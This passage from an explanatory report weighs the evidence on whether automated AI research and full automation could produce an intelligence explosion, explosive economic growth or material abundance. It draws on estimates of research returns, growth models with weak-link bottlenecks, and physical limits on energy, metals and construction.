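Efficiency and capability each have their own version of *r*, and both must be above 1 for an explosion to occur. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, with 95 per cent ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22. He drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges the published evidence allows, and 49 per cent of them led to an explosion. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to estimate one. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the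 draws. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of about ten, and knowing the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

The model counts only the computing power that runs AI workers, and leaves out the dispute over whether those workers also need full-size experiments. If they do, the chance of an explosion is lower than the estimated 49 per cent.

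The capability estimate also rests on the strong assumption that only length makes a research task hard for AI. Nobody outside the companies has a list of the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli used the *time horizon* measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli combined this with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests and concluded that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people.

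### How long each round takes

AI improves in rounds, although a smooth formula treats its progress as continuous. In each round, a person or machine has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before the next round can start. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the *generation time* and shows that it limits what a feedback loop can do. If a round can never take less than three months, at most eight fit into two years. Each round adds a finite amount, so AI can't become infinitely capable by any date, whatever the value of *r*.

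Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each round may bring a bigger gain than the last. But growth would reach infinity at a finite date only if the length of each round fell towards zero quickly enough. Ord considers this very unlikely. Training a large model can take three months or more. Companies can shorten some rounds by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and an AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. These quick changes affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so the useful ones would probably run out soon. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades.

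Ord thinks a plausible path starts with AI improving exponentially at the speed of human research. Growth accelerates as machines take over the research and shorten each round of improvement, then settles into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter. Finally it levels off at a ceiling, which might come from the available data, the limits of silicon chips or the energy of a single star.

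This counts against Singularity Utopia's premise that machine intelligence can grow without limit. Ord found that in 2003 even Kurzweil preferred an equation that never reaches infinity, because he had trouble seeing how "infinite knowledge" could come from a finite world. But a finite explosion could still be enormous. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

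He also warns against some measures people use to track the loop. A METR time horizon could become infinite without paradox if an AI did the kinds of task in METR's tests with perfect reliability, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. That gap also weakens Tadepalli's estimate of capability, since the remaining research may depend on those skills.

### What the laboratories report

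AI already does much of the work at the companies that develop it, but most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. It also reports that Claude, its AI model, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development under only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

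Anthropic got the second figure by dividing its work into 378 categories, weighting them by the time staff spent on each, and rating how far AI had automated them. Because it published only the totals, outsiders can't check the ratings or see which kinds of work people still do.

The share of work that AI does also doesn't measure the rate of progress. If 26 per cent of the work, measured in staff time, no longer took any staff time, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much. AI would have to do half of the work to double their output in this way. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people still have to supervise and experiments still need chips.

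Direct estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. Anthropic's researchers said in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put the figure at 1.4 to 2 times. People may be poor judges of their own productivity gains. A 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI had made them slower.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows how much the company values the work, but not how much faster its models improve as a result. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's research that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

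Cunningham and colleagues used figures like these to ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests. Making software about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to the index. If the returns to research are exactly 1, each point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent, for the acceleration to sustain itself.

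Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Even if the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported were accurate, it would be only 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the loop does not seem to sustain itself yet, though they think it is getting stronger.

That conclusion depends heavily on *r*. With Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.9 for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, and the reported gain would just pass it. Ho and Whitfill counted only researchers, while Cunningham and colleagues count all research inputs, so the two measures aren't quite the same. But the example shows that the available data aren't enough to distinguish a loop that is about to accelerate from one that is about to fade. The studies also don't come from entirely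 separate groups, since Whitfill helped to write the estimates of *r*, the study of computing power and this calculation.

### Better at what?

If the favourable estimates are right, experiments don't hold up research, and AI takes over the remaining tasks, AI companies would have far more machine intelligence than they have today, possibly within a couple of years. Singularity Utopia's and Musk's forecasts depend on this result, but even this might be narrower than it sounds.

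Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the *narrow* abilities that help AI improve AI from the *broad* ones that the rest of the economy can use. AI needs only the narrow ones to keep improving itself. It learns fastest where a computer can check answers quickly and cheaply, as with code or mathematical proofs, and much of AI research is like that. A system can try thousands of changes to a training program and keep those that make it run faster, but it can't test thousands of cancer drugs that way. AI research could therefore accelerate while economic output did not, although a narrow advance, such as a way to learn from much less data, might spread to other work.

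Chan and colleagues similarly concede that AI that is superhuman at everything may not speed up technology by much, since experiments, supply chains and regulations would still take time. The variables in these models are software quality, research labour and computing power, so a value of *r* well above 1 would not be evidence of how much wheat a field can yield, how many houses a town will allow or how quickly anyone can build a power station.

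## Growth models: when cheap intelligence makes everything cheap

Better AI lowers the price of a house or a loaf only if machines take over more of the building and baking. Economists study this automation with models that treat production as a long list of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who also co-wrote the study of falling research productivity, applies this approach to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He thinks that AI may well speed up growth, but that most of the gains won't come until machines can do nearly everything.

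### Output as a chain of tasks

A phone company gains little from a brilliant design if its factory fails. Economists sometimes explain such bottlenecks with the O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of the others.

The usual formula for total output *Y* is

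*Y* = (*a*₁*Y*₁^ρ + *a*₂*Y*₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the amounts of each task that get done, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are their weights. The formula is simplest when σ is 0.5, because ρ is then −1 and

*Y* = 1 / (*a*₁/*Y*₁ + *a*₂/*Y*₂ + …)

Suppose there are two tasks, each with a weight of one half, and people start with one unit of each, so that output is 1. If machines then supply the first task without limit, its term shrinks to zero and output rises to 1/0.5 = 2. Output can't rise further because the amount of the second task hasn't changed.

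The same reasoning works for any σ below 1. If a task that accounts for a share *s* of the economy becomes infinitely plentiful, its term drops out, and output rises by the factor

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the arithmetic is the same as for the house whose lot kept its price while everything else became free. The table gives the rise in output for three shares of the economy.

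| What becomes infinitely plentiful | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| A third of the economy | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of the economy | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

These are single jumps in output, and even the largest is finite. But if σ is 1 or more, making even one task infinitely plentiful would make output infinite. Singularity Utopia's claim that enough intelligence would end every other shortage amounts to assuming that σ is at least 1, or that intelligence can do every task.

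### Checking Jones's examples

In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones said that infinite software would make Americans "just 2% richer", because an infinite amount of any task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. This rule holds only if σ is about 0.5. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports another of his examples. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, and this made up half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19 per cent. The formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2, but if σ is 0.5, GDP would double.

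The two examples therefore can't use the same σ. The choice hardly affects the software result, since the gain is tiny at any plausible value, but the gain from cognitive labour could equal about a decade of ordinary growth or a doubling of income, depending on σ.

The formula also holds everything else constant, so it ignores what the replaced workers do next. Suppose that cognitive labour, other labour and machines each earn a third of GDP, and that σ is 0.3. Infinite cognitive output then adds 19 per cent to GDP. If all the office workers moved into the remaining human jobs, such as nursing, wiring and building, and did them as well as the existing workers, the workforce in those jobs would double. Under the same formula, total output would then rise by about 48 per cent. Retraining takes time, so the true gain would probably fall between the two figures initially, which is still far from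 enough to make goods free.

### What is known about σ

Nobody has measured σ between all the tasks in an economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti infer it from how easily firms replace workers with machines. One review of many such estimates arrived at 0.3, and two recent studies found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Some of this replacement happens because machines take over tasks from people, which σ doesn't include. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper limits and use 0.3.

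They also look at computers, the closest precedent for cheap machine intelligence. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should be devoting a growing share of their spending to it. The share of American business income that went to computing equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, but has fallen to about 3 per cent since 2000. Computing became so cheap that its share of income fell even though businesses use far more of it, as a σ below 1 predicts.

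This is good evidence about computers that needed people to tell them what to do, but it is less conclusive about AI. Computers' share falls when they get better at tasks they already do and rises when they take over tasks from people. The decline since 2000 shows that the first effect has been stronger. If AI let computers do most office work, the share might climb steeply even if σ stayed at 0.3. The series also counts only equipment, so it may miss some of the value software adds.

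### Seventy years of automation

Average American income has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time without permanently raising the rate. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next to do so.

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much of this growth came from automation. They used official accounts for American private business from 1950 to 2023 and for five industries, including farming, car making and computers. The accounts don't record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how automated each task was in each decade.

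By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks that people still did.

In the model, a firm gains nothing at first from automating a task, because it switches as soon as the machine costs no more than the worker. The gain comes later, as machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. About 35 per cent of business income went to machines, so their faster improvement added roughly 0.35 × 3.6 = 1.26 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew by an average of 1.2 per cent a year, so the machines' faster improvement is enough to explain all of that growth.

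They then estimated that if machines had kept improving at that pace after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth. If this is right, making machines better at the same tasks soon stops helping, and further growth depends on giving them new tasks.

The weakest part of the study is its use of ChatGPT to estimate how much work machines took over. In their January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti themselves called this the key "weak link" in their results. If tasks passed to machines only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which leaves little of the finding. The study's results have also changed over time. In the January version, freezing automation in 1950 eliminated essentially all productivity growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation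 and Future AI* (2026), the notes on a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation, though that may be a different measure. The 87 per cent figure is from March.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti used these measurements to simulate the future. In their model, businesses spend part of their output on research, which makes machines better at every task. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. But ideas get harder to find, at a rate taken from Bloom and colleagues, so doubling the stock of ideas takes about eight times as much research.

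In one run of the model, machines everywhere keep improving at the rate they have in private business as a whole. In the other, they improve as fast as machines have in the computer industry.

| | Like private business so far | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people in productivity growth | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Share of human tasks that machines take over each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
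| Growth of income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | After 2100, if ever | Around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

On the first path, the average American in 2045 would earn about 50 per cent more than in 2025, hardly more than under ordinary 2 per cent growth. On the second, interpolating between the published growth rates gives an average income roughly five times that of 2025. An economy that rich could easily afford plenty of basic goods, though the model doesn't show who would receive the income.

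The dates on the second path are probably too early, even if its assumptions are right. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 per cent, about twice the long-run American average. If the economy switched to this path in 2026 instead, income would become infinite around the mid-2060s.

Jones and Tonetti label all their versions preliminary, and the simulations have changed between versions as much as the historical analysis has. In the January version, growth eventually reached at least 5 per cent a year in every scenario, and income in 2060 was 19 per cent higher than it would have been with constant growth. In the March version, the gain for 2060 was 13 per cent on the slower path. Growth on the faster path has since been revised from nearly 10 per cent by 2040 to 13 per cent. Income does not become infinite near 2045 in any of these revisions.

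### Why the explosion waits for the last tasks

With σ at 0.3, automating most of the economy raises output surprisingly little. To multiply output by ten, infinitely productive machines would have to take over 99.5 per cent of the economy. The figure is 90 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 99.99 per cent at σ = 0.2. Nearly all the gain therefore comes when machines take over the last remaining tasks.

What happens then depends on whether every task can eventually be automated. If people must always do 5 per cent of the work, perfect automation of the rest would raise output 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at 0.5 per cent a year, at which income would take about 140 years to double. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. On the slower path, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so even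 decades of growth data might not show which one is happening.

Automating everything is not enough for an explosion. The simulated economy invests 20 per cent of its output, and 5 per cent of its machines wear out each year. If machines did all the work and $100 worth of them produced $40 of goods a year, $8 would go to investment, of which $5 would only replace worn-out machines. Machines and output would then both grow by 3 per cent a year indefinitely. If machines became twice as productive, growth would rise to 11 per cent, and if four times as productive, to 27 per cent. Growth accelerates only while machines keep improving, and it reaches infinity at a finite date only if rising output also speeds up the improvement.

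Aghion, Jones and Jones had earlier found much the same condition in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but bottlenecks may restrain it if some tasks are not automated. Jones and Tonetti count Korinek and Suh (2024), Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) and Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2025) among those who have highlighted the possibility of explosive growth. But they also cite Benjamin Jones (2025), who suggests that bottlenecks could limit the effect on growth even when AI automates research and development.

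For the case in which human tasks dwindle towards zero but never quite disappear, Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the feedback in one number, Φ. It does for the whole economy what *r* does for AI research. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. It is roughly

Φ ≈ (*p* + *x*/(1 − σ)) / *g*

where *p* is the yearly growth in people's own productivity, *x* is the share of human tasks that machines take over each year and *g* is the growth of output. For private business this gives (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1. For the computer industry it gives (0.5 + 4/0.7)/3, or about 2.

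For private business, Φ is just below 1, the threshold for an explosion. An automation rate of 1.75 per cent instead of 1.7 would bring it up to 1, and ChatGPT's estimates are nowhere near that precise. If σ were 0.5 and nothing else changed, Φ would be 1.3, and the economy would already be heading for a slow explosion. The model is therefore better evidence about how fast growth would explode than about whether it ever will.

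Even the speed depends on how much of the model one keeps. Jones and Tonetti's simplified version is a single equation from the same family as von Foerster's doomsday curve. With the computer industry's numbers, it reaches infinity 23 years after 2020, in 2043, which would support the 2045 date. With the same numbers, the full simulation, in which people keep doing the tasks hardest to automate for decades, takes almost 40 years.

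### The dispute over pace

The most detailed reply to Jones and Tonetti accepts their model but disputes its inputs. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The blogger expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and thinks this one difference explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth.

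People did 19 per cent of tasks in 2023, according to ChatGPT's estimates. If machines continued to take over 1.7 per cent of those tasks a year, people would still do about 13 per cent of all tasks in 2045. At the computer industry's rate of 4 per cent, people would do about 8 per cent. Machines would have to take over about 23 per cent a year, almost six times the computer industry's rate, to do nine tenths of the remaining human work within ten years. Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario is therefore well short of what many AI researchers mean by AGI.

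Bayesian Investor has a reasonable case for expecting a break with the past. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from systems that learn many kinds of task at once. A model fitted to machines that each did one job may be of little use for predicting the effects of machines that can learn any job.

The evidence about robots is much weaker. The blogger cites METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, along with two research projects on robot dexterity, and claims that the trend carries over to physical work. But METR's tests measure work on a computer, and the ability to write a month's worth of code doesn't show that a system can rewire an old house. Someone would also still have to build the robots.

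The blogger also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. That is true in Jones and Tonetti's model, where production needs only people and machines, and people can always build more machines. But in the same post, the blogger expects other weak links after 2030, such as limited energy. The formula applies equally to a nurse's time and a megawatt of power, so a low σ would keep restraining growth as long as any essential input stayed scarce.

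*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two groups' forecasts mainly to the economists' belief in weak links. Jones and Tonetti's simulation may overstate how long those links last, because new ideas in it improve machines at all tasks in fixed proportions, so a shortage of electricians can't lead researchers to concentrate on robot electricians. Simon's history of raw materials suggests that high prices do attract inventors. If they also attract AI researchers, the last weak links could disappear sooner than in the simulation.

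How much this matters depends on the task. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include looking after a confused patient with dementia overnight, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. More spending might well produce a robot that can rewire a building, but it can't do much to automate sport, because spectators mostly want to watch people play. Failing to automate sport would not hold up the production of bread or houses, though, because neither depends on it.

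Jones and Tonetti also report two estimates of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth over a decade. Acemoglu's estimate is less than 0.1 percentage points, and Aghion and Bunel's is about 0.7. The latter exceeds the speed-up on Jones and Tonetti's own slower path, where growth rises by only about half a point by 2075, but neither estimate resembles an explosion.

### Baumol's cost disease

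Weak links also affect what people spend money on. Baumol's cost disease makes haircuts more expensive as wages rise elsewhere, and in the task model it gradually spreads to the whole economy. Suppose machines make half of everything, people make the other half, and σ is 0.5. The table shows what happens if the machines' output grows and the people's output stays the same.

| Machine-made output | Total output | Share of spending on the machine-made half |
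|---|---|---|
| 1 (at the start) | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.1% |

When machines produce a hundred times as much, their products take only 1 per cent of spending. The other 99 per cent goes on work done by people, such as nursing and teaching, although nobody gets more of it than before. People aren't worse off, since they have the same care and a hundred times as many manufactured goods, but their bills would make life seem very expensive.

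This helps explain how large falls in price can have small effects on GDP. At σ = 0.3, even infinite software would add less than 1 per cent to GDP. Food, clothing and electronics could become nearly free while the economy grew at an ordinary rate, because households would spend almost all their money on care and housing. Modest growth forecasts are therefore strong evidence against full post-scarcity, but much weaker evidence against abundance of the basic goods that machines can make from start to finish.

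A high average income doesn't guarantee that everyone can afford nursing care. If nursing still needed people, its price would rise with nurses' pay, and someone whose own income had not kept up could afford less of it than today.

GDP also leaves out some benefits. Conversable Economist points out that if AI helped the average person live several decades longer in good health, that could matter more than any effect on output.

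### Infinite income and free goods

Once income in the model becomes infinite, the equations no longer describe an economy, just as von Foerster's equation stopped describing a population. The model is useful for the years before that date, when output is large but finite. A machine that builds a hospital in those years can't build a bridge at the same time. Growth also depends on putting some of the output into new machines instead of things people can use. Both trade-offs are scarcity in the economists' sense, even with growth at 50 per cent a year.

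The model also has only one product, so it can't show which goods would become cheap first, and it leaves out land, minerals and energy. Leaving these out is harmless for the past, when labour was the main constraint, but it matters a great deal for a future in which machines do all the labour. Whatever remained scarce would then become the main constraint, as people's time is in the simulation. In his slides, Jones calls weak links "the source of scarcity" and notes that they earn high returns. Singularity Utopia said nearly the same of intelligence. If Jones is right, making intelligence plentiful would raise the price of whatever became the next weak link.

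Full automation would also change who receives income. In the simulation, machine owners' share of income rises from about 40 per cent to 100 per cent, leaving none for labour. People who owned no machines would depend on redistribution. Jones expects that such a rich economy would have an enormous amount to redistribute, though he thinks the transition might be hard.

Even if everyone had the same income, some things would still have to be rationed by price or by queue. If everyone's income rose a thousandfold, a street with a hundred plots would still have room for only a hundred households, and the price of a plot would probably rise about a thousandfold too.

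## What physics allows, and how fast industry could grow

Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't include land, metals or power stations, so no physical limit can stop its growth. The real economy does have a physical limit, though it is well above today's level. For 2045, how quickly industry could approach that limit matters more, because mines, factories and power lines take time to build.

### Sunlight, land and metals

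Kurzweil, whose chain of cheap goods begins with solar power, has said that 0.01 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth would cover all human energy use. This is correct. Earth intercepts about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 0.012 per cent of that. (A terawatt is the output of about a thousand large nuclear reactors.)

Collecting the energy takes more room than the percentage suggests, because panels turn only part of the light into electricity and get none at night. The physicist Damon Binder, who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made some of the most detailed estimates of what a fully automated economy could build. His *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026) estimates that covering all the world's land with panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts. At that rate, supplying the 20 terawatts the world uses today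 would take an area the size of Spain. Ten times as much energy would take about 3 per cent of all land, or half the area of the Sahara, and a hundred times as much would take a third of all land, which is more than the area of Asia. The areas might be smaller, since electric motors waste much less energy than engines that burn fuel.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, is more optimistic. It claims that the sunlight on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times today's energy. For the oceans, this is true only if panels convert all the light into useful energy. The claim is wrong for deserts, because they cover only about a tenth of the planet and even perfect panels would need more than a tenth of their area.

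Metals run short at about the same scale as land. The table scales Binder's figures to ten and a hundred times present energy use. Reserves are deposits miners could work profitably today.

| Material (million tonnes) | Needed for 200 terawatts | Needed for 2,000 terawatts | World reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 5,500 | 55,000 | 87,000 |
| Copper | 180 | 1,770 | 980 |
| Nickel | 52 | 520 | 140 |
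| Tin | 2.5 | 25 | 6 |
| Iodine | 18 | 180 | 6.3 |
| Caesium | 0.6 | 6 | 0.2 at most |

At ten times present use, demand would exceed reserves only for iodine and caesium. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder thinks engineers could design cells without caesium. At a hundred times, copper, nickel and tin would run short too. Binder writes that copper would become a constraint only once panels covered most of the land, but his figures suggest that the 1,500 million tonnes he lists as known resources, a broader category than reserves, would run out at about 1,700 terawatts, with less than 30 per cent of the land covered. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, as it already does in most overhead power lines.

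These quantities are for a very light system that lasts one year, while today's panels last about 25 years. Miners would have to keep supplying more metal unless nearly all of it could be recycled every year.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. At 20 terawatts this hardly affects the climate, because Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the Sun and reflects the rest. It would begin to matter at around 1 per cent of the absorbed sunlight, or 1,200 terawatts, which is 60 times what people use now. The time needed to get there is

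years = ln(60) / ln(1 + yearly growth rate)

This gives 207 years if energy use grows by 2 per cent a year, 16 years if it grows by 30 per cent, and six years if it doubles every year.

Earth radiates heat into space at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. An extra 1 per cent of heat therefore raises the temperature by about a quarter of 1 per cent, or 0.6°C. Feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, would probably double or triple this warming.

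How much energy people can use before this happens depends on where the energy comes from. Fusion, like fission and fossil fuels, produces heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Forethought gives the extreme case of fusion plants that produce half as much power as Earth receives in sunlight, which would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that already reaches Earth, and most of it would have turned into heat without them.

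Solar power also adds some heat, because panels are often darker than the ground they cover. If desert sand reflects 35 per cent of sunlight and a panel reflects 10 per cent, the panel absorbs an extra 25 per cent, which is more than most panels convert into electricity. On dark ground or at sea, this extra absorption mostly disappears. Panels in orbit that beamed their power down would add heat to Earth just as fusion does.

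Waste heat therefore would not prevent abundance in basic goods. Even if fusion supplied ten times today's energy, the direct warming would be about 0.1°C. But waste heat does rule out unlimited production on Earth. Industry could move into space, where Forethought estimates that solar farms could capture over a billion times as much energy again. But a billionfold increase is only 30 doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in about 30 years.

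### Robots that build robots

Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to lead to an *industrial explosion*, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. Today a company that buys more machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. If robots could do nearly all manual work, including mining, construction and making robots, each round of building would add both machines and workers, so output could keep doubling. Forethought estimates that output could double every few years, or even every few months. It adds that peak growth might be faster still, since some living things copy themselves within days.

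Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and argued that none decisively rules out economic growth of around 30 per cent a year, about ten times today's rate. This does not show that such growth will happen.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast industry could grow using US government input-output tables for 2017, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A steel mill, for example, buys ore, power and machinery, and the machinery maker buys steel. Other government tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. From these, Binder calculated how fast the whole system could copy itself if it reinvested everything it made. If $100 worth of factories and machines can produce new ones at a rate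 of $59 a year, after replacing what wears out, and the new ones are put to work immediately, the total doubles in about 1.2 years.

Reinvestment explains most of the difference from today's economy, which consumes about four fifths of what it produces. Replacing the workers costs little in this calculation. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, if it worked as fast as a person and rarely broke down. Binder found that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth much.

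Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) gives more detail, and the table compares his results with the others.

| Source | Main assumptions | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI can replace most human labour | About 2.6 years, at 30% a year |
| Forethought | Robots do nearly all skilled manual work | A few years, or even months |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* | 2017 methods, nearly all plants running day and night, everything reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years |
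| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* | The same, but people consume part of the output | 1.2 to 2.2 years |
| Binder | The same methods, without fossil fuels | Nearer two years than one |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* | Light, short-lived solar panels, with energy as the only limit | 10 days to a month |

The last row is an upper limit on how fast one industry could grow, not a forecast. It is based on how long a solar power system takes to generate the energy needed to build another one. The design uses a type of solar cell not yet deployed on a large scale, and Binder accepts that robots, vehicles and chips might take longer to copy than panels. The estimates of one to two years are more useful for judging the 2045 date because they are based on production methods that already exist.

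### From today's factories to 2045

These doubling times apply to an economy that already consists mostly of mines, steelworks and machine makers. Today's economy produces too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery to grow that fast. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) models the transition, assuming that robots and AI can already do all the work. If half of output goes into investment and new capital takes half a year to become productive, American energy production doubles in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

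Suppose every later doubling also takes 2.3 years. If full automation became possible in 2030, energy production in 2045 would be about 50 times today's. It would be about 11 times today's if automation came in 2035, and only two and a half times if it came in 2040. The result is also sensitive to the other assumptions. With 30 per cent of output invested and a delay of one year, the first two doublings take more than ten years, so automation in 2035 would bring less than a fourfold increase by 2045.

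Elevenfold growth might be enough to make basic goods plentiful. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He thinks this would be possible within a decade or so of full automation.

But a fast-growing economy need not produce the things people want. When growing at its maximum speed, Binder's economy makes machinery, metals and power stations instead of consumer goods. He expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would outbid other buyers for equipment and construction workers. An economy that reinvested half its output could double the supply of consumer goods every 20 months, but rival companies and countries might reinvest more than that, or build weapons.

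### Mines, power lines and chip plants

The weakest assumption in these forecasts is construction speed. Most large factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. Binder expects that robots working day and night will put up most structures in three to six months. But some of the power and mining projects that factories depend on take much longer today. A nuclear power station commonly takes six to ten years to build, a long high-voltage line takes five to fifteen years including planning, and a new mine often takes more than fifteen years from discovery to the first metal.

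At these speeds, a copper deposit discovered next year might not start producing until shortly before 2045. Two generations of nuclear plants would fit into the same period if companies waited to learn from the first before starting the second. Crews can build a solar farm in about a year, but it may still have to wait for a power line.

Robots would shorten only part of these delays. If a mine needs ten years for surveys, approvals and financing, then five years for construction, building it ten times as fast cuts the total from 15 years to 10.5. Expanding existing mines is faster. AI could also speed up the surveys and paperwork, but a government might still want time to hear objections.

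Worse ore is a smaller problem than slow permits. The average copper ore was about 2 per cent metal in 1900 and is about 0.5 per cent now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would mean mining about as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would have to use ore with about 0.15 per cent copper and would need 3.3 times as much equipment to mine each tonne of metal. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow the economy. Oil is a harder limit, because building an economy five times as large with today's methods would take more oil than is left, so Binder also considers an all-electric economy.

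Robots need chips, and how fast chip plants could grow is a more open question. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which robots build chip factories, whose chips train better AI, which designs better robots. A commenter on Binder's work doubted that even massive spending could double the output of such a complex industry every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, and that companies could start building extra plants early. He also admitted that he had not investigated this in detail and that one of his broader industries might contain a hidden bottleneck. The tables are in dollars, so they can't show whether extra money would bring the most specialized chip-making machines sooner.

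Binder accepts that regulation would slow the expansion but doubts that it could stop it, because if one country or American state refused robots, another would accept them and take the business. This is persuasive for a factory, which can go almost anywhere, but less so for a copper mine, which has to be where the copper is, or for homes in a town that doesn't want them.

Governments might also restrict growth because of the environmental damage it does. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. They note that humanity has already crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, which are estimates of how much disturbance to the climate, wildlife and other natural systems is safe. AI could make production cleaner, but they expect the increase in output to outweigh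 those gains, partly because people tend to use more of whatever becomes more efficient. Physics doesn't make this outcome inevitable, and some forms of growth need much less material than others. But at a hundred times today's energy use, solar panels would cover a third of the land, and it is hard to see how that could happen without destroying a great deal of nature.

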